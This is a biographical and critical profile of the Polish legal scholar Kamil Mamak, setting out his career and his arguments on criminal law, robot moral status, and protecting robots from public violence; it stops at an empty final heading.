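# Kamil Mamak, criminal lawyer and philosopher of robots

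## Who is Kamil Mamak, and what posts has he held?

Kamil Mamak is a Polish legal scholar and philosopher, with doctorates in law and philosophy. He is an associate professor in the Department of Criminal Law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He also leads ROBOCRIM, a project on the philosophical foundations of criminal law in the age of robots. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, funds the project. Throughout his work on machines, Mamak asks whether a robot can be the victim of an offence and what the law should do when a robot causes harm.

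In September 2025 Mamak discussed the ethics and law of robots on the morning show of the Polish public channel TVP2. Mamak (2025) wrote on Bluesky that one of the questions he answered there was what is wrong with kicking a robot. He thinks the wrong goes beyond damaging someone's property, and that criminal law should protect some robots even if they feel nothing.

### The ideas behind the two questions

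A philosopher would probably start by asking whether the kicked robot has moral status, meaning that its treatment matters morally for its own sake. On most views a dog has moral status, so someone who beats a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it. Someone who smashes a bicycle wrongs only the person who wanted to ride it, because the bicycle has no moral status. Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a moral patient, and a being that can do wrong and deserve blame for it a moral agent. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, since people can wrong it but can't reasonably blame it for anything.

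Much of Mamak's work is about how the law should treat people's reactions to robots. Many philosophers tie moral status to the capacity to suffer. By that test, a robot that feels nothing has no more moral status than a bicycle, but people react to the two differently. *Social Robots and Society*, an introductory chapter on the ethics of social robots, discusses this reaction as anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nature and technology. It gives that tendency as one reason why robots that look and behave like people can be socially disruptive.

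Harm that robots cause raises the question of agency instead. Suppose a delivery robot, running on software that has learned from experience, swerves on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Blaming the robot seems pointless, so a prosecutor looks for a human: the programmer, the manufacturer or the firm that sent the machine out. Often this works. If the firm skipped a brake test, the case is ordinary negligence. A responsibility gap opens when the machine causes harm and no human had enough control or foresight for blame to be fair. Radio Kraków, reporting on Mamak's grant, explained that criminal law builds on moral and legal responsibility, which falls on someone who controlled their own behaviour and could foresee its effects. Such a person becomes harder to find as machines do more on their own.

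The gap is more awkward for criminal law than for other kinds of law. In a civil case, the injured pedestrian sues for money, and a legislature can require the manufacturer or an insurer to pay even if nobody was at fault. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes on behalf of the public, and a conviction marks the defendant as a wrongdoer and may lead to prison. It would be unjust to do that to a person who could not have known what the machine would do, whereas it is not unjust to make an insurer pay.

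On Mamak's view of criminal law, doing nothing also has drawbacks. In his description of ROBOCRIM on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, he says that one of criminal law's main aims is to stabilise society by providing a way to respond when someone does wrong. If robots cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, the law cannot provide that response.

### Two doctorates in Kraków

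Mamak had degrees in law and philosophy and was working on two doctorates when he contributed to *Postępowanie karne a inne postępowania represyjne* (Czarnecki, 2016), a collection on criminal procedure, according to its biography of him. One doctorate was in Jagiellonian University's Department of Criminal Law, and the other was in the Department of the Philosophy of Nature at the Pontifical University of John Paul II, also in Kraków. He also worked at the Jagiellonian's student law clinic, sat on the board of the Cracow Institute of Criminal Law, and was editor-in-chief of an online law review that came out of the university's law students' society. He was the Polish ombudsman's ambassador at the law faculty and wrote a blog on criminal law, philosophy and technology.

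In a biography accompanying his talk for the University of Haifa, *Ethical dilemmas and Self-driving Cars*, Mamak said he had spent five years at the clinic. He had finished his law doctorate by then and was still working on his philosophy doctorate, which places the talk between 2018 and 2020. Its subject came from his law thesis, part of which dealt with the limits that criminal law sets on programming a self-driving car for a crash.

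Mamak received his law degree from the Jagiellonian University in 2018 and his philosophy degree from the Pontifical University in 2020, according to *Kamil Mamak*, the Behaviour in Crisis Lab's profile on a Jagiellonian University site. The University of Helsinki's research portal lists his assistant professorship at the Jagiellonian as starting on 4 December 2018. In these early years he also won a research grant from the National Science Centre, the Polish state's funder of basic research, and the Polish minister's scholarship for outstanding young scientists, according to the Behaviour in Crisis Lab.

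### Helsinki

Mamak has also been affiliated with RADAR (Robophilosophy, AI Ethics and Datafication Research). According to the University of Helsinki, the group began in 2019 in practical philosophy, the branch that deals with ethics and action. Most of its members' work is conceptual, such as asking what sort of thing a robot is or whether it makes sense to hold one responsible. The University of Helsinki's *Robophilosophy, AI ethics, and Datafication* also mentions projects in which they help to develop social robots and study the psychology of people who deal with them.

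He joined as a postdoctoral researcher and kept his job in Kraków. The acknowledgments in a Cambridge University Press book on humans and robots list him as holding both posts. In them, the editors thank him for helping to bridge gaps between disciplines and languages while an artist and the book's contributors worked on the illustrations.

The exact dates of his time in Helsinki are hard to establish, partly because old biographies of him are still online. The Behaviour in Crisis Lab's profile describes him as a postdoc in Helsinki and an assistant professor in Kraków, but it also lists a book on crimes against robots as forthcoming. Routledge published that book in 2023, so he had the Helsinki post before then. The University of Helsinki lists him as a participant in a project with Finnish public research funding from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2025, which is good evidence that he worked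 with the university but weaker evidence that it employed him. A University of Helsinki news item, *Addictions in digital environments and criminal law among robots*, which seems to date from the second half of 2024, describes him as a researcher at the university's Faculty of Social Sciences.

Mamak probably worked at the University of Helsinki from 2022, or somewhat earlier, until at least 2024. By November 2025 his Bluesky profile listed only the Jagiellonian as his university. He still had a connection with Helsinki, though, and announced that month that funding from its university library had made the Routledge book free to download.

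His closest collaborators there are philosophers. Raul Hakli is a university researcher in practical philosophy. Pekka Mäkelä, who managed the Finnish-funded project, has a doctorate in the same field and coordinates research at the Helsinki Institute for Social Sciences and Humanities. According to his University of Helsinki *Curriculum Vitae*, he was also the institute's vice-director from January 2023 to the end of 2025. Between 2021 and 2024 Mäkelä led a project, with Hakli as a participant, on what happens inside groups of humans and social robots. In July 2025 Mäkelä and Hakli were at the Institute for Ethics in AI in Oxford with Mamak and a joint paper on a related question, whether working alongside AI or a robot should reduce a person's criminal responsibility. Tomi Kokkonen, another member of the RADAR circle, is a university lecturer in Helsinki's Department of Philosophy, History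 and Art Studies, according to the University of Helsinki.

Mamak also works with people outside Helsinki. He and Anna Puzio, a philosopher of technology who has worked at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, wrote a paper on the risks of forming bonds with AI systems and presented it at Friedrich-Alexander University in Germany in November 2025. Earlier, he wrote an article with Kaja Kowalczewska of the University of Wrocław against giving military robots a human shape, which the university announced in *New piece from Kaja Kowalczewska!*.

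### Habilitation and the present post

In Poland, scholars can earn a further degree after the doctorate, called the habilitation, for a body of research done since. Under the country's higher education law, reviewers assess whether the candidate's scientific achievements meet the statutory requirements, according to *Review in the Habilitation Proceedings* (2026). A council of scholars in the discipline concerned then makes the decision, under the rules for Kraków in Jagiellonian University's *The procedure of proceedings for the conferment of academic degrees* (2023).

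Mamak's habilitation is in law. He wrote on 5 June 2025 that he had received it that day at a ceremony in the Collegium Maius, a historic building of the university. He also publishes about robots in philosophy journals, which is not an obvious fit for a system that awards degrees by discipline. Six days before the ceremony, while announcing a career-planning workshop at the University of Silesia, he called his path across disciplines rewarding but challenging and wrote, "Academia praises interdisciplinarity, yet often stays mono-disciplinary."

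He was promoted soon afterwards or at about the same time. *Informacja o konkursie* (2025), a Jagiellonian University job notice dated 14 July, already lists him as "dr hab.", meaning he holds the habilitation, and "prof. UJ", a professorship granted by the university and separate from the title of professor that the Polish president confers. Mamak translates "prof. UJ" as associate professor, which is still the best description of his post in late 2026. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, places him in Kraków and lists new work from 2026 on the design of animal-like robots, and his European grant has several years to run.

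### The European grant

ERC Starting Grants fund risky but potentially groundbreaking projects for up to five years, and are open to researchers who earned their doctorate two to seven years before the call, according to Poland's National Science Centre (NCN, 2024). Mamak earned his law doctorate in 2018, which put him within that window for the 2024 call, under which CORDIS lists ROBOCRIM. The University of Helsinki puts the grant at about €1.5 million over five years.

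Radio Kraków reported that Mamak's ERC Starting Grant was the Jagiellonian University's first in law. Piotr Alexandrowicz, a legal historian in Poznań, won a Starting Grant in the same call, and Research in Poland (2024) described his as the first ERC grant at any Polish law faculty.

It is not clear exactly when Mamak won his ERC grant. The ERC announced 494 Starting Grants on 5 September 2024, and Research in Poland highlighted two Poles among the winners, Alexandrowicz and the psychologist Łukasz Bola. Mamak was not one of them, although his project's host institution is in Kraków. Perhaps he applied through Helsinki, which announced the grant as a success of its own faculty, and later moved the project to Poland. Or he may have received the money later than the others, if a place opened up on the list.

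The project probably started between the autumn of 2024 and the spring of 2025, and will probably end in 2029 or 2030. The University of Helsinki gives its duration as 2024 to 2028, but that can't be quite right, because the call's results came out in September 2024 and a five-year grant would run until at least the autumn of 2029. Work had certainly begun by the summer of 2025. Mamak presented an outline of the project's theory at the Law and Society Association's conference in Chicago that May, and in June he was at the University of Bergamo with what he already described as findings.

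Mamak told Radio Kraków that the grant would let him build a research team. In a July 2025 notice, Jagiellonian University offered a full-time research assistantship on the project, based in the Department of Criminal Law. The job would start on 1 October 2025 and last six months at first, and up to 48 months in all. Candidates needed a master's degree in law, philosophy, sociology or a related field, and the first duty listed was to work on the status of robots in criminal law. Mamak advertised the job on Bluesky as one for a PhD researcher. The university planned to choose someone by 22 August 2025. Mamak is the only project member named in the notice.

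## How did he move from Polish criminal law to robots?

Mamak began writing about robots before he finished either doctorate, on criminalfuture.com, his blog for general readers. An artist illustrated the blog as a graduation project, finished in June 2016. The project's Behance page, *Design and preparation of illustrations for the book and blog*, lists the titles of 30 essays, including "Punishments for robots" and "Legal protection of hybrids of animals and robots" alongside essays on drones, pickpockets and flogging. Wolters Kluwer published the collection in 2017 as *Prawo karne przyszłości* (The Criminal Law of the Future).

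### The Criminal Law of the Future

Mamak's main aim in the book was to interest people in these problems and get them thinking about creative solutions, according to Jagiellonian University's *Legal dilemmas of the future*. Many of the essays start from a news story or a science fiction film. In one, he imagines a drug that makes a prisoner experience a thousand-year sentence in eight hours. It would save the state a lot of money, but it would not keep dangerous people away from the public. In another, he points out that life sentences get longer as people live longer. On the Polish figures he used, a 30-year-old's remaining life expectancy had risen from 40.4 years to 44.9.

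In his essay on deaf children, Mamak considered whether a deaf-mute couple who wanted a deaf-mute child, and had one, had committed a crime. Zuzanna Gądzik's review, *Kamil Mamak, Prawo karne przyszłości*, mentions two articles of the Polish Criminal Code that he considered. Article 156 covers grievous bodily harm, which includes destroying someone's hearing. Article 157a covers harm to a child who has been conceived but not yet born. Both require a victim who exists, at least as a foetus, when the harm happens, but these parents acted before conception. Mamak concluded that no law protected a person's health at that stage, so the parents had committed no offence.

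Writing a new offence to fill the gap would be hard. If the parents picked a particular donor or embryo, a different choice would have given them a different child, so their choice didn't make the deaf child worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

The book's essay on animal-robot hybrids is the closest to Mamak's later work. He asked whether someone who torments or kills such a hybrid should be criminally liable, and according to Gądzik he connected this with whether the hybrid can feel pain. He later stopped treating pain as the deciding question.

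Gądzik, a criminal lawyer at the Catholic University of Lublin, thought the chapter on robots was the most interesting and coherent in the book. She found his arguments too thin for some of his proposed reforms, such as abolishing certain offences because prosecutors rarely use them. She also complained that he sometimes overlooked basic principles of criminal law, including humane treatment and rehabilitation.

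### Self-driving cars

In one of the essays, about cars that kill people, Mamak distinguished fully automated cars with no steering wheel from cars in which a human driver must be ready to take over. Polish law holds the driver responsible for everything to do with driving, which still works for cars that need a human driver. If nobody in the car is driving, he expected responsibility to move to the manufacturer and the firms that maintain the car.

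In his law thesis and his University of Haifa talk, he turned to what a manufacturer may program the car to do when a crash is unavoidable. Mamak argued that criminal law rules out some answers in advance, although many people had hoped that ethicists would settle the question and engineers would then write the answer into the software. The software can't prefer a young child to a middle-aged man, because the law doesn't grade lives by quality. It also can't compare numbers of deaths, because the law doesn't allow lives to be added up, which is a problem for the popular view that the car should kill as few people as possible. The law does, however, rank life above health and health above property.

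He also claimed that the law could never forbid owners to reprogram their cars to always save them, because criminal law has to accept the instinct for self-preservation. He admitted that the public might find this unacceptable, since people with expensive cars would get better protection. I doubt that his conclusion follows. The law is lenient with people who save themselves in a sudden emergency because they are frightened and have no time to think, but an owner who changes the software at home has plenty of time.

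### Memoirs and smartphones

Mamak kept writing about ordinary criminal law while his interest in robots grew. One of his Polish monographs, *Digital Revolution and Criminal Law*, covers how crime is changing in the age of the internet and AI. It sold out and was reissued unchanged in a second edition in 2025, according to the bookshop zakupywgodzine.pl. Another is *Filozofia karania na nowo* (New look at the philosophy of punishment). The university catalogued it in April 2021, the year after his philosophy doctorate, so it may have grown out of that thesis. PhilPeople lists a 2021 article on whether the law should criminalise medical fake news, and a forthcoming one on the criminal responsibility of people with unusual power to spread disinformation.

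In October 2021 he and four colleagues from his department argued in an article, *Should gains from criminal knowledge be forfeited?* (Mamak, Barczak-Oplustil and colleagues, 2021), that the state should take the money criminals make from their stories. Their test is whether the person could have earned the money without the crime. The Polish example was a gangster nicknamed Masa, who testified for the state and became one of the country's best-paid writers with his books about the mafia. His royalties are an indirect benefit of crime because he earned them from knowledge he gained through his crimes.

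According to the article, forfeiture doesn't punish offenders twice, because it only returns them to the financial position they were in before the crime. A judge shouldn't shorten a prison sentence because the offender will also lose the profits, which suggests that losing them isn't part of the punishment.

Free speech is a harder problem. In 1991, the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that made publishers hand over a criminal's earnings from such stories to a state board. Mamak and colleagues reply that offenders remain free to speak and lose only the profit. But that was also true under the New York law, so the reply probably wouldn't satisfy an American court. They also accept that the state should not take the money once a conviction has been expunged, and that strict forfeiture could discourage useful books, such as a former hacker's advice on how to avoid being hacked.

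In November 2025 Mamak applied the argument to Nicolas Sarkozy, the former French president, who was about to publish a memoir of his 20 days in prison. This stretches the argument quite far, because the book was about prison life. If any income a person could not have earned without a conviction is a benefit of crime, then so is the salary of a former prisoner who works for a prison charity.

Mamak's work on punishment also draws on the extended mind thesis, the idea that tools can be part of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, using the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook the way other people consult their memories. In a 2024 article (abstract on PhilArchive), Mamak applies the thesis to smartphones and argues that it could revive the stagnant debate about alternatives to existing punishments. If a phone is part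 of its owner's mind, taking it away affects the person as well as their property.

In one of the early essays, he had called for internet access in prisons, worried that long-term prisoners would fall behind as technology changed. In a later publication, which he announced in May 2025, he based the case on the extended mind thesis and wrote that technologies such as the internet help to make us who we are. The practical argument is probably the better one for a prison governor, who can accept it without deciding where the mind ends. The philosophical argument matters more for sentencing, because it implies that a prisoner without a phone loses more than freedom of movement.

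### Whether to save a robot or a human

Mamak draws on his training in both law and philosophy in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (July 2021). Assuming that robots have moral status, he asks which someone should save if they can save either a robot or a human. He first applies the main theories of what makes a being a moral patient to this question.

The most widely accepted theory bases moral status on a being's properties, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. On this theory, a robot with the mind of an insect should clearly give way to a human. But if a robot's mind is much like ours, preferring the human starts to look like discrimination based on what someone is made of. And if robots surpass us in the properties that matter, perhaps they should come first, a position Mamak attributes to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. However, people disagree about which properties count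 and how to detect them in a machine. John Danaher proposes relying on behaviour instead. If a robot acts roughly like a being with moral status, he argues, we should treat it like one.

Kant gives the simplest answer. He thought a man who shoots his old dog does not wrong the dog but damages his own humanity, which he needs in dealing with people. If robots are like the dog, people may have reasons to treat them kindly, but only the human has moral status, so we should save the human.

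Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel base moral status on the relations people form with robots. Mamak finds this approach the least clear guide in an emergency. He thinks it probably favours humans, because the relations start with them, but he notes Coeckelbergh's reply that a human starting point doesn't necessarily mean humans matter more.

Environmental ethics gives different answers depending on whether it puts humans or whole ecosystems at the centre. Mamak mentions the gorilla that a Cincinnati Zoo worker killed in 2016 to protect a three-year-old who had fallen into its enclosure. Some environmental ethicists weren't sure the killing was right. Joshua Gellers, who extends an ecosystem-centred view to robots, reviewed Mamak's paper for the journal, and Gunkel edited it.

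Although the philosophy leaves some room for saving the robot, Mamak argues that the law leaves almost none. The European Convention on Human Rights allows killing only in a few situations, such as defending a person from unlawful violence, and saving an object isn't one of them. Polish law goes further and requires people to help. Under Article 162 of the Criminal Code, someone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or grievous injury can go to prison for up to three years, unless helping would put the rescuer or another person in similar danger.

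In a hypothetical case, a loaded cart is rolling down a warehouse ramp towards a worker who has fallen. Ewa, the only person nearby, can stop it by pushing a humanoid robot into its path. She knows it is a robot, but she has grown fond of it and can't bring herself to push. The worker dies. Because the robot isn't a person in law, Ewa could have saved him without endangering herself or another person, so she has committed the offence. The robot's price makes no difference. In Mamak's own example, a bystander must use an expensive coat to put out the flames on a burning person if nothing else is available.

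Now suppose that Ewa mistakes the robot for a man. She believes that she can save the worker only by killing someone else, so she does nothing and the worker dies. She hasn't committed the offence, because it requires intent. Mamak objects to bringing Danaher's theory into law for the same reason. If we treat robots that act like humans as humans, we may fail to save the people whom the law puts first.

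The argument about Ewa's duty doesn't apply everywhere. In England and most American states, a stranger generally has no legal duty to rescue anyone, so a bystander who spared the robot would often commit no crime. Mamak used Poland as an example, and his broader claim that the law ranks human life above robots doesn't depend on Article 162.

### Would people really spare the robot?

As evidence that people might do this, Mamak cites a 2019 experiment by Sari Nijssen and colleagues. Participants read about a group of anonymous people in danger of death or serious injury. They could save the group by sacrificing one individual who was otherwise safe: a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. Participants were less likely to sacrifice a robot described as having thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions, according to Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019).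 Mamak called the results alarming.

They are a reason for concern, but choosing an answer in a story is very different from watching someone die. A later experiment, reported in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), supports part of the finding. It compared many features of AI systems, and a human-like body was among those that most increased how wrong people thought it was to harm one. That is evidence of moral concern, though the participants didn't have to choose between a robot and a human life. Nijssen's wider research found that adults tend to be more willing to save a robot that looks human, but that its appearance made them distrustful when their own life was at stake, according to IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*.

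Mamak recommends that people be able to recognise a humanoid robot at a glance, even from a distance, perhaps by a light or an object sticking out of its head. A driver with a second to choose would then know to hit the robot rather than a person. He would limit this requirement to places where safety is at stake, such as streets, and exempt sex robots, which people use in private. He also recommends that robots signal what they are to other machines, because a self-driving car could mistake a robot for a person just as a human driver could. He rejects a general ban on building human-like robots, which he thinks would fail because the robots are too useful and the wish to build them is too strong.

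These measures would help Ewa if she mistook the robot for a man, but much less if she knew it was a robot and still couldn't push it, as in the case of Nijssen's participants. For that situation, Mamak suggests only that society should be told plainly to sacrifice robots for humans, however cute the robots are.

Putting humans first in an emergency is compatible with protecting robots at other times. Mamak points out in the same paper that a farmer may lawfully kill his animals but can still be punished for cruelty to them.

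## Why does he want criminal law to protect robots that may feel nothing?

Mamak mainly wants the law to protect people who see attacks on robots. In *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022), he argues that attacking a life-like robot in public should be a petty offence, for much the same reason that Polish law fines people who swear or undress in the street. This argument applies whether or not the robot feels anything.

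One of his cases is from California, where in 2019 a drunk person knocked over K5, a Knightscope security robot, and kicked it repeatedly. *Wired* discussed the attack in an article titled "Of Course Citizens Should Be Allowed to Kick Robots". Mamak set out to defend the opposite view, at least for some robots in some places.

### Four arguments he doesn't rely on

People who want to protect robots usually argue from the robots' moral status. Mamak goes through four such arguments. He thinks any of them could justify a ban in theory, but that legislators are unlikely to act on them soon.

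If moral status depends on properties such as consciousness, a robot that can suffer deserves protection, and few people object to that in principle. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1964 that a robot's material shouldn't decide whether it can have rights. But such properties are hard to detect in a machine, and Mamak thinks today's robots seem to lack them anyway.

Kant's argument about the old dog avoids this difficulty, because it depends on how cruelty affects the cruel person. *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* describes how several ethicists now apply the argument to robots that look like people or animals. Blay Whitby, who called for limits on robot abuse before Mamak did, worried that such abuse could lead to violence against humans and compared it with violent video games. Mamak replies that many studies of these games have found no strong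 evidence that they make players violent.

Robert Sparrow draws on virtue ethics to argue that cruelty to a robot can reveal a vicious character even if the person never goes on to hurt anyone. He may be right, but criminal courts normally punish people for what they do, and having a bad character isn't an offence.

The relational argument draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. In *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010), Coeckelbergh takes from it the idea that we can know objects only as they appear to us, and concludes that moral significance lies in the relation between a person and a robot. Gunkel reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Emmanuel Levinas, a philosopher who based ethics on our encounter with the "other". Gunkel wants that category to include robots (Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2026).

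Mamak's main objection to the Kantian, virtue and relational arguments is that too few people accept them for a legislature to rely on. Experts still disagree. In *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, Liu and Wang (2026) find shortcomings in the property and relational approaches and in Danaher's focus on behaviour.

### From swearing to kicking

Mamak compares violence against robots with three existing contraventions. Article 140 of the Polish Code of Contraventions punishes indecent acts in public, such as going naked, with detention, restriction of liberty, a reprimand or a fine of up to 1,500 złoty. Article 141 covers indecent words and pictures. A 1982 law on sobriety forbids drinking alcohol in public, except in places meant for it.

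The law allows nakedness, swearing and drinking at home, so Mamak infers that it restricts them in public only because they make other people uncomfortable. In 1992 the Polish Supreme Court described an indecent act as one that sharply contradicts accepted norms and causes widespread disgust, anger and indignation. Mamak argues that if people react similarly to violence against robots, a legal system that bans public nudity should ban this violence too.

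This is an argument about coherence, so it works only on people who accept the existing bans. Someone who opposes police fines for swearing could be just as coherent by calling for the repeal of Article 141. It is also unclear how much Poland needs a new provision. If onlookers feel the disgust that the Supreme Court described, a court could perhaps already use Article 140, and if they don't, the analogy fails. A separate rule would mainly make the law clearer.

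Mamak proposes the wording "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." The punishment would be a reprimand or a fine, with no jail and no criminal record, which is milder than the punishment under Article 140.

### Which attacks would count?

If a man beats his own robot dog with a stick in a park, in front of strangers, but doesn't break it, property law hardly applies, because the dog is his and still works. Under Mamak's proposal he has committed a contravention, though he wouldn't have if he had beaten it just as hard in his living room. Mamak departs from Kant here, since a law meant to stop people from becoming cruel would have to cover beatings at home too.

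The ban would cover only intentional violence, so a cyclist who accidentally runs into the robot dog would not be breaking it. Mamak also exempts artistic violence, but this doesn't follow from his reasoning, because a performance artist who smashes a robot in a town square does it on purpose and may upset the crowd just as much. Freedom of expression could justify the exemption as a separate argument.

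He excludes software robots, because lawyers generally understand public places as physical ones. He also excludes public screenings of violence against robots. *The Robo-Barbie Dilemma* (2025) has a wider scope, grouping social robots with sex dolls, ChatGPT and video game characters as things people have made to resemble moral patients. It considers whether the debate about wrongdoing in games can help us decide how to treat them.

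Mamak uses the term "life-like" so that people can know in advance which robots they may not attack. Kate Darling had earlier proposed protecting social robots, which are designed to interact with people socially. Mamak objects that an attacker often can't tell what a robot is for, whereas anyone can see whether it looks like a person or an animal. A sophisticated robot shaped like a stone would get no protection, because hardly anyone would feel for it. He compares this test with Danaher's theory in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, but Danaher uses a robot's behaviour to decide its moral status, while Mamak uses its appearance only to decide whether a rule applies.

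His test also avoids the old problem of defining a robot. In a 2025 paper with Kokkonen, Hakli and Mäkelä, he went further and proposed giving up on a definition. He summarised the idea on Bluesky as treating robots as members of a robot kingdom, like animals in the animal kingdom.

K5 is a difficult case for this test. It is a smooth, roughly cone-shaped machine on wheels, with no face or limbs, so it looks more like the stone than the dog. If the kicks did little damage, the attack in California might well be legal under Mamak's rule. His other examples don't fit much better. Videos of engineers kicking Boston Dynamics robots upset many people, but they saw the kicks on a screen. Vandals in the United States destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, but destroying someone else's robot is generally a crime already. The ban would mostly matter when someone attacks a robot with a face or limbs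 and either does little damage or owns the robot.

### Do people mind enough?

As evidence that people mind when robots are abused, Mamak cites an analysis of tweets about hitchBOT, in which people tended to describe the vandals as morally corrupt. He also cites a survey in which online users mostly opposed rights for AI and robots but supported protecting them from cruelty. In 2022 this evidence was suggestive, but it wasn't strong support for a fine. The people who tweeted had chosen to comment on a famous robot with a story, and people can disapprove of cruelty without wanting the police to punish it. Mamak himself asked for more research before any legal decision.

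*Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) analysed 1,395 stories in which 465 people described how humans might treat robots well or badly. The stories presented robots as moral patients about equally often whether the robots looked like humans, animals or machines. This suggests that a ban limited to life-like robots would leave out some robots whose mistreatment people also think is wrong. However, the 2024 experiment on AI features found that a human-like body did increase moral concern, though less than the ability to express emotions did.

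Mamak's argument depends on how people feel when they watch a real attack, which neither study measured. Psychologists have not even settled whether it makes sense for humans to feel empathy for robots. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* (2025), a review article, begins with hitchBOT and asks that question.

If the robots can't suffer, the state could tell people so instead of fining anyone. Mamak replies that people's discomfort doesn't seem to come from ignorance. He cites a study by Lima and colleagues in which people assigned punishment and responsibility to machines even though they didn't think the machines had mental states. But that study is about blame, and people might blame a machine without pitying it. Film audiences are probably a better comparison, since they cry over characters they know aren't real.

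### Too many offences, or too many rights?

Some legal scholars think that states already punish too much, and that enforcing morality makes this worse. Mamak takes this concern seriously but says that anyone who rejects his proposed ban for this reason should also reject the ban on public indecency. He admits that spitting and screaming in public upset people too, and that the law doesn't widely prohibit them. He answers that violence against robots is new and will matter more as robots become more common and life-like. That is a good reason to discuss such violence early, but it doesn't show why the law should ban it before banning spitting.

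A bigger problem is that public discomfort could also be used to justify punishing harmless behavior. In many places, passers-by have been disgusted by the sight of a same-sex or mixed-race couple, and that was no reason to fine the couple. Mamak says his provision responds to people's reactions whether or not the robot's moral status justifies them. He could answer that people have good reason to object to seeing violence but not to seeing a couple kiss. But he would then have to explain what is bad about violence against something that can't be hurt, which is the debate he wanted to avoid.

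Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that robots are artefacts, that we are free not to build ones with moral claims on us, and that treating them as moral patients distracts from the people responsible for them. Mamak can reply that his ban doesn't depend on moral status. But he admits that it could have "moral side effects". Robots would get some protection in practice, and the ban might also change what people think of them, just as he says criminalising rape within marriage changed people's views. So he largely accepts the charge that his ban could bring in robot rights indirectly, and says that opponents of those rights could treat this as a reason to reject the ban.

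In *Humans, Neanderthals, robots and rights* (2022), Mamak argues that robots would never have all human rights, even if they were our moral equals, because much of the law depends on the kind of bodies we have. A right to food, for example, would be of little use to a machine that runs on a battery. He thinks even Neanderthals, who were very similar to us, might have needed a different legal status. The argument fits his view that rescuers must put humans first.

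### Inga and Otto

The ban on public violence would not help someone who loses a robot at home. Mamak considers that loss in *Should criminal law protect love relation with robots?* (2024, according to PhilPeople). He assumes that robots have no inner life and are not moral patients, so the protection he considers is for the person who loves the robot.

In his example, Inga has lived for 40 years with a robot called Otto. She eats with him, has sex with him and calls him her partner, although she understands he has no inner life. One day a guest kicks Otto to pieces while Inga screams. The police decide no crime was committed, because they consider a 40-year-old robot scrap metal.

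Property law handles this badly. Polish criminal law doesn't cover damage below a certain value, and Mamak mentions that shoplifters use calculators to stay under the limit for theft. A robot's price falls over the years, while Inga's attachment probably grows. If she leases Otto, a company that doesn't care about the case may also be the one to decide whether to pursue it.

Mamak points out that criminal law already protects attachments to things that have no feelings and may not exist. Article 196 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to offend others' religious feelings by publicly profaning an object of worship, and no court has to decide whether there is a god. Article 261 protects monuments because of what they commemorate. The law also lets a witness refuse to testify against an unmarried domestic partner. To decide who counts as one, the Supreme Court looks for emotional, physical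 and economic ties between the couple. Mamak thinks Inga and Otto meet this test.

Mamak therefore proposes a new crime of destroying a robot that is someone's domestic partner. The destruction must be irreversible, the attacker must know about the relationship, and prosecutors would act only if the human partner asked them to. If the human partner died, the robot would become ordinary property again.

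The comparison with monuments helps, but a whole community can value a monument, whereas almost nobody except Inga may value Otto. The comparison with couples is weaker because the emotional tie runs only one way. Mamak accepts this and says Inga's feelings are enough.

Mamak's test also seems too narrow for his own reasoning. A widower who has spent ten years with a robot dog may grieve as much as Inga, but he wouldn't qualify because the relationship isn't sexual. Article 126 of the Code of Contraventions would fit the widower's case better. It covers the destruction of things with no monetary value, such as the only photograph of a grandparent. Mamak finds it insufficient because a contravention isn't a crime, and he wants the law to recognise the attack on Otto as a public wrong.

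That makes over-criminalisation a more serious objection here than it was to a fine for kicking. Mamak replies that criminal law should adapt when new wrongs emerge in society that are as serious as those it already punishes. He presents the provision as a starting point for discussion and doesn't propose a particular penalty. To those who ask why no similar crime protects love between spouses, he answers that the law already protects a husband or wife for their own sake, whether or not anyone loves them.

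### The book and the designer

Mamak brought these subjects together in *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law*, published in September 2023. The book's main claim is that property law misses part of what is wrong with attacking robots that have bodies and take part in social life, and that the law should also consider how people experience these robots. This phenomenological approach supplements questions about what robots are. The central chapters apply it to mistreatment, sex robots and relations with robots, and later ones turn to religion and the police. Mamak has since begun to extend the approach to criminal law as a whole.

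The police chapter follows Mamak's short conference paper *How Should the Law Treat Attacks on Police Robots?* (2022). Police robots are a useful case because someone who knocks over a patrol robot may do very little damage and still get in the way of the police.

Independent reviews of the book have been slow to appear. Mamak announced one in the *Journal of Criminal Justice Education* in November 2025, more than two years after publication. Critics of the wider debate, however, have pointed out that companies design robots to provoke these reactions, which is a problem for any approach based on appearances.

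In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids argues against Danaher that a robot's behaviour is poor evidence of self-awareness if engineers built it to act self-aware, because the design already explains the behaviour. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises a similar worry about the relational approach. Companies design social AI to evoke moral responses, so we need another way to tell which relations really give a machine moral status.

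Mamak took up the designer's role in May 2025, in a five-page reply to Abootaleb Safdari, a philosopher who had been at the University of Bremen. Safdari takes an enactive view of relational ethics, which means roughly that people make sense of others by actively engaging with them. Mamak's conclusion is also his title, "The Designer of A Robot Determines Its Position Within The Moral Circle". This is plausible if moral status depends on relations, since a designer can strongly influence how people relate to a robot, for example by giving it big eyes and a whimper.

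Mamak's ban on public violence against robots is less vulnerable to deception because it protects witnesses, who can be upset by an attack even if the robot feels nothing. But it would still give manufacturers some control over who breaks the law. Knightscope, for example, could probably bring K5 under the ban by giving it a face.

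## How does he think criminal law should respond to harm done by robots and advanced AI?

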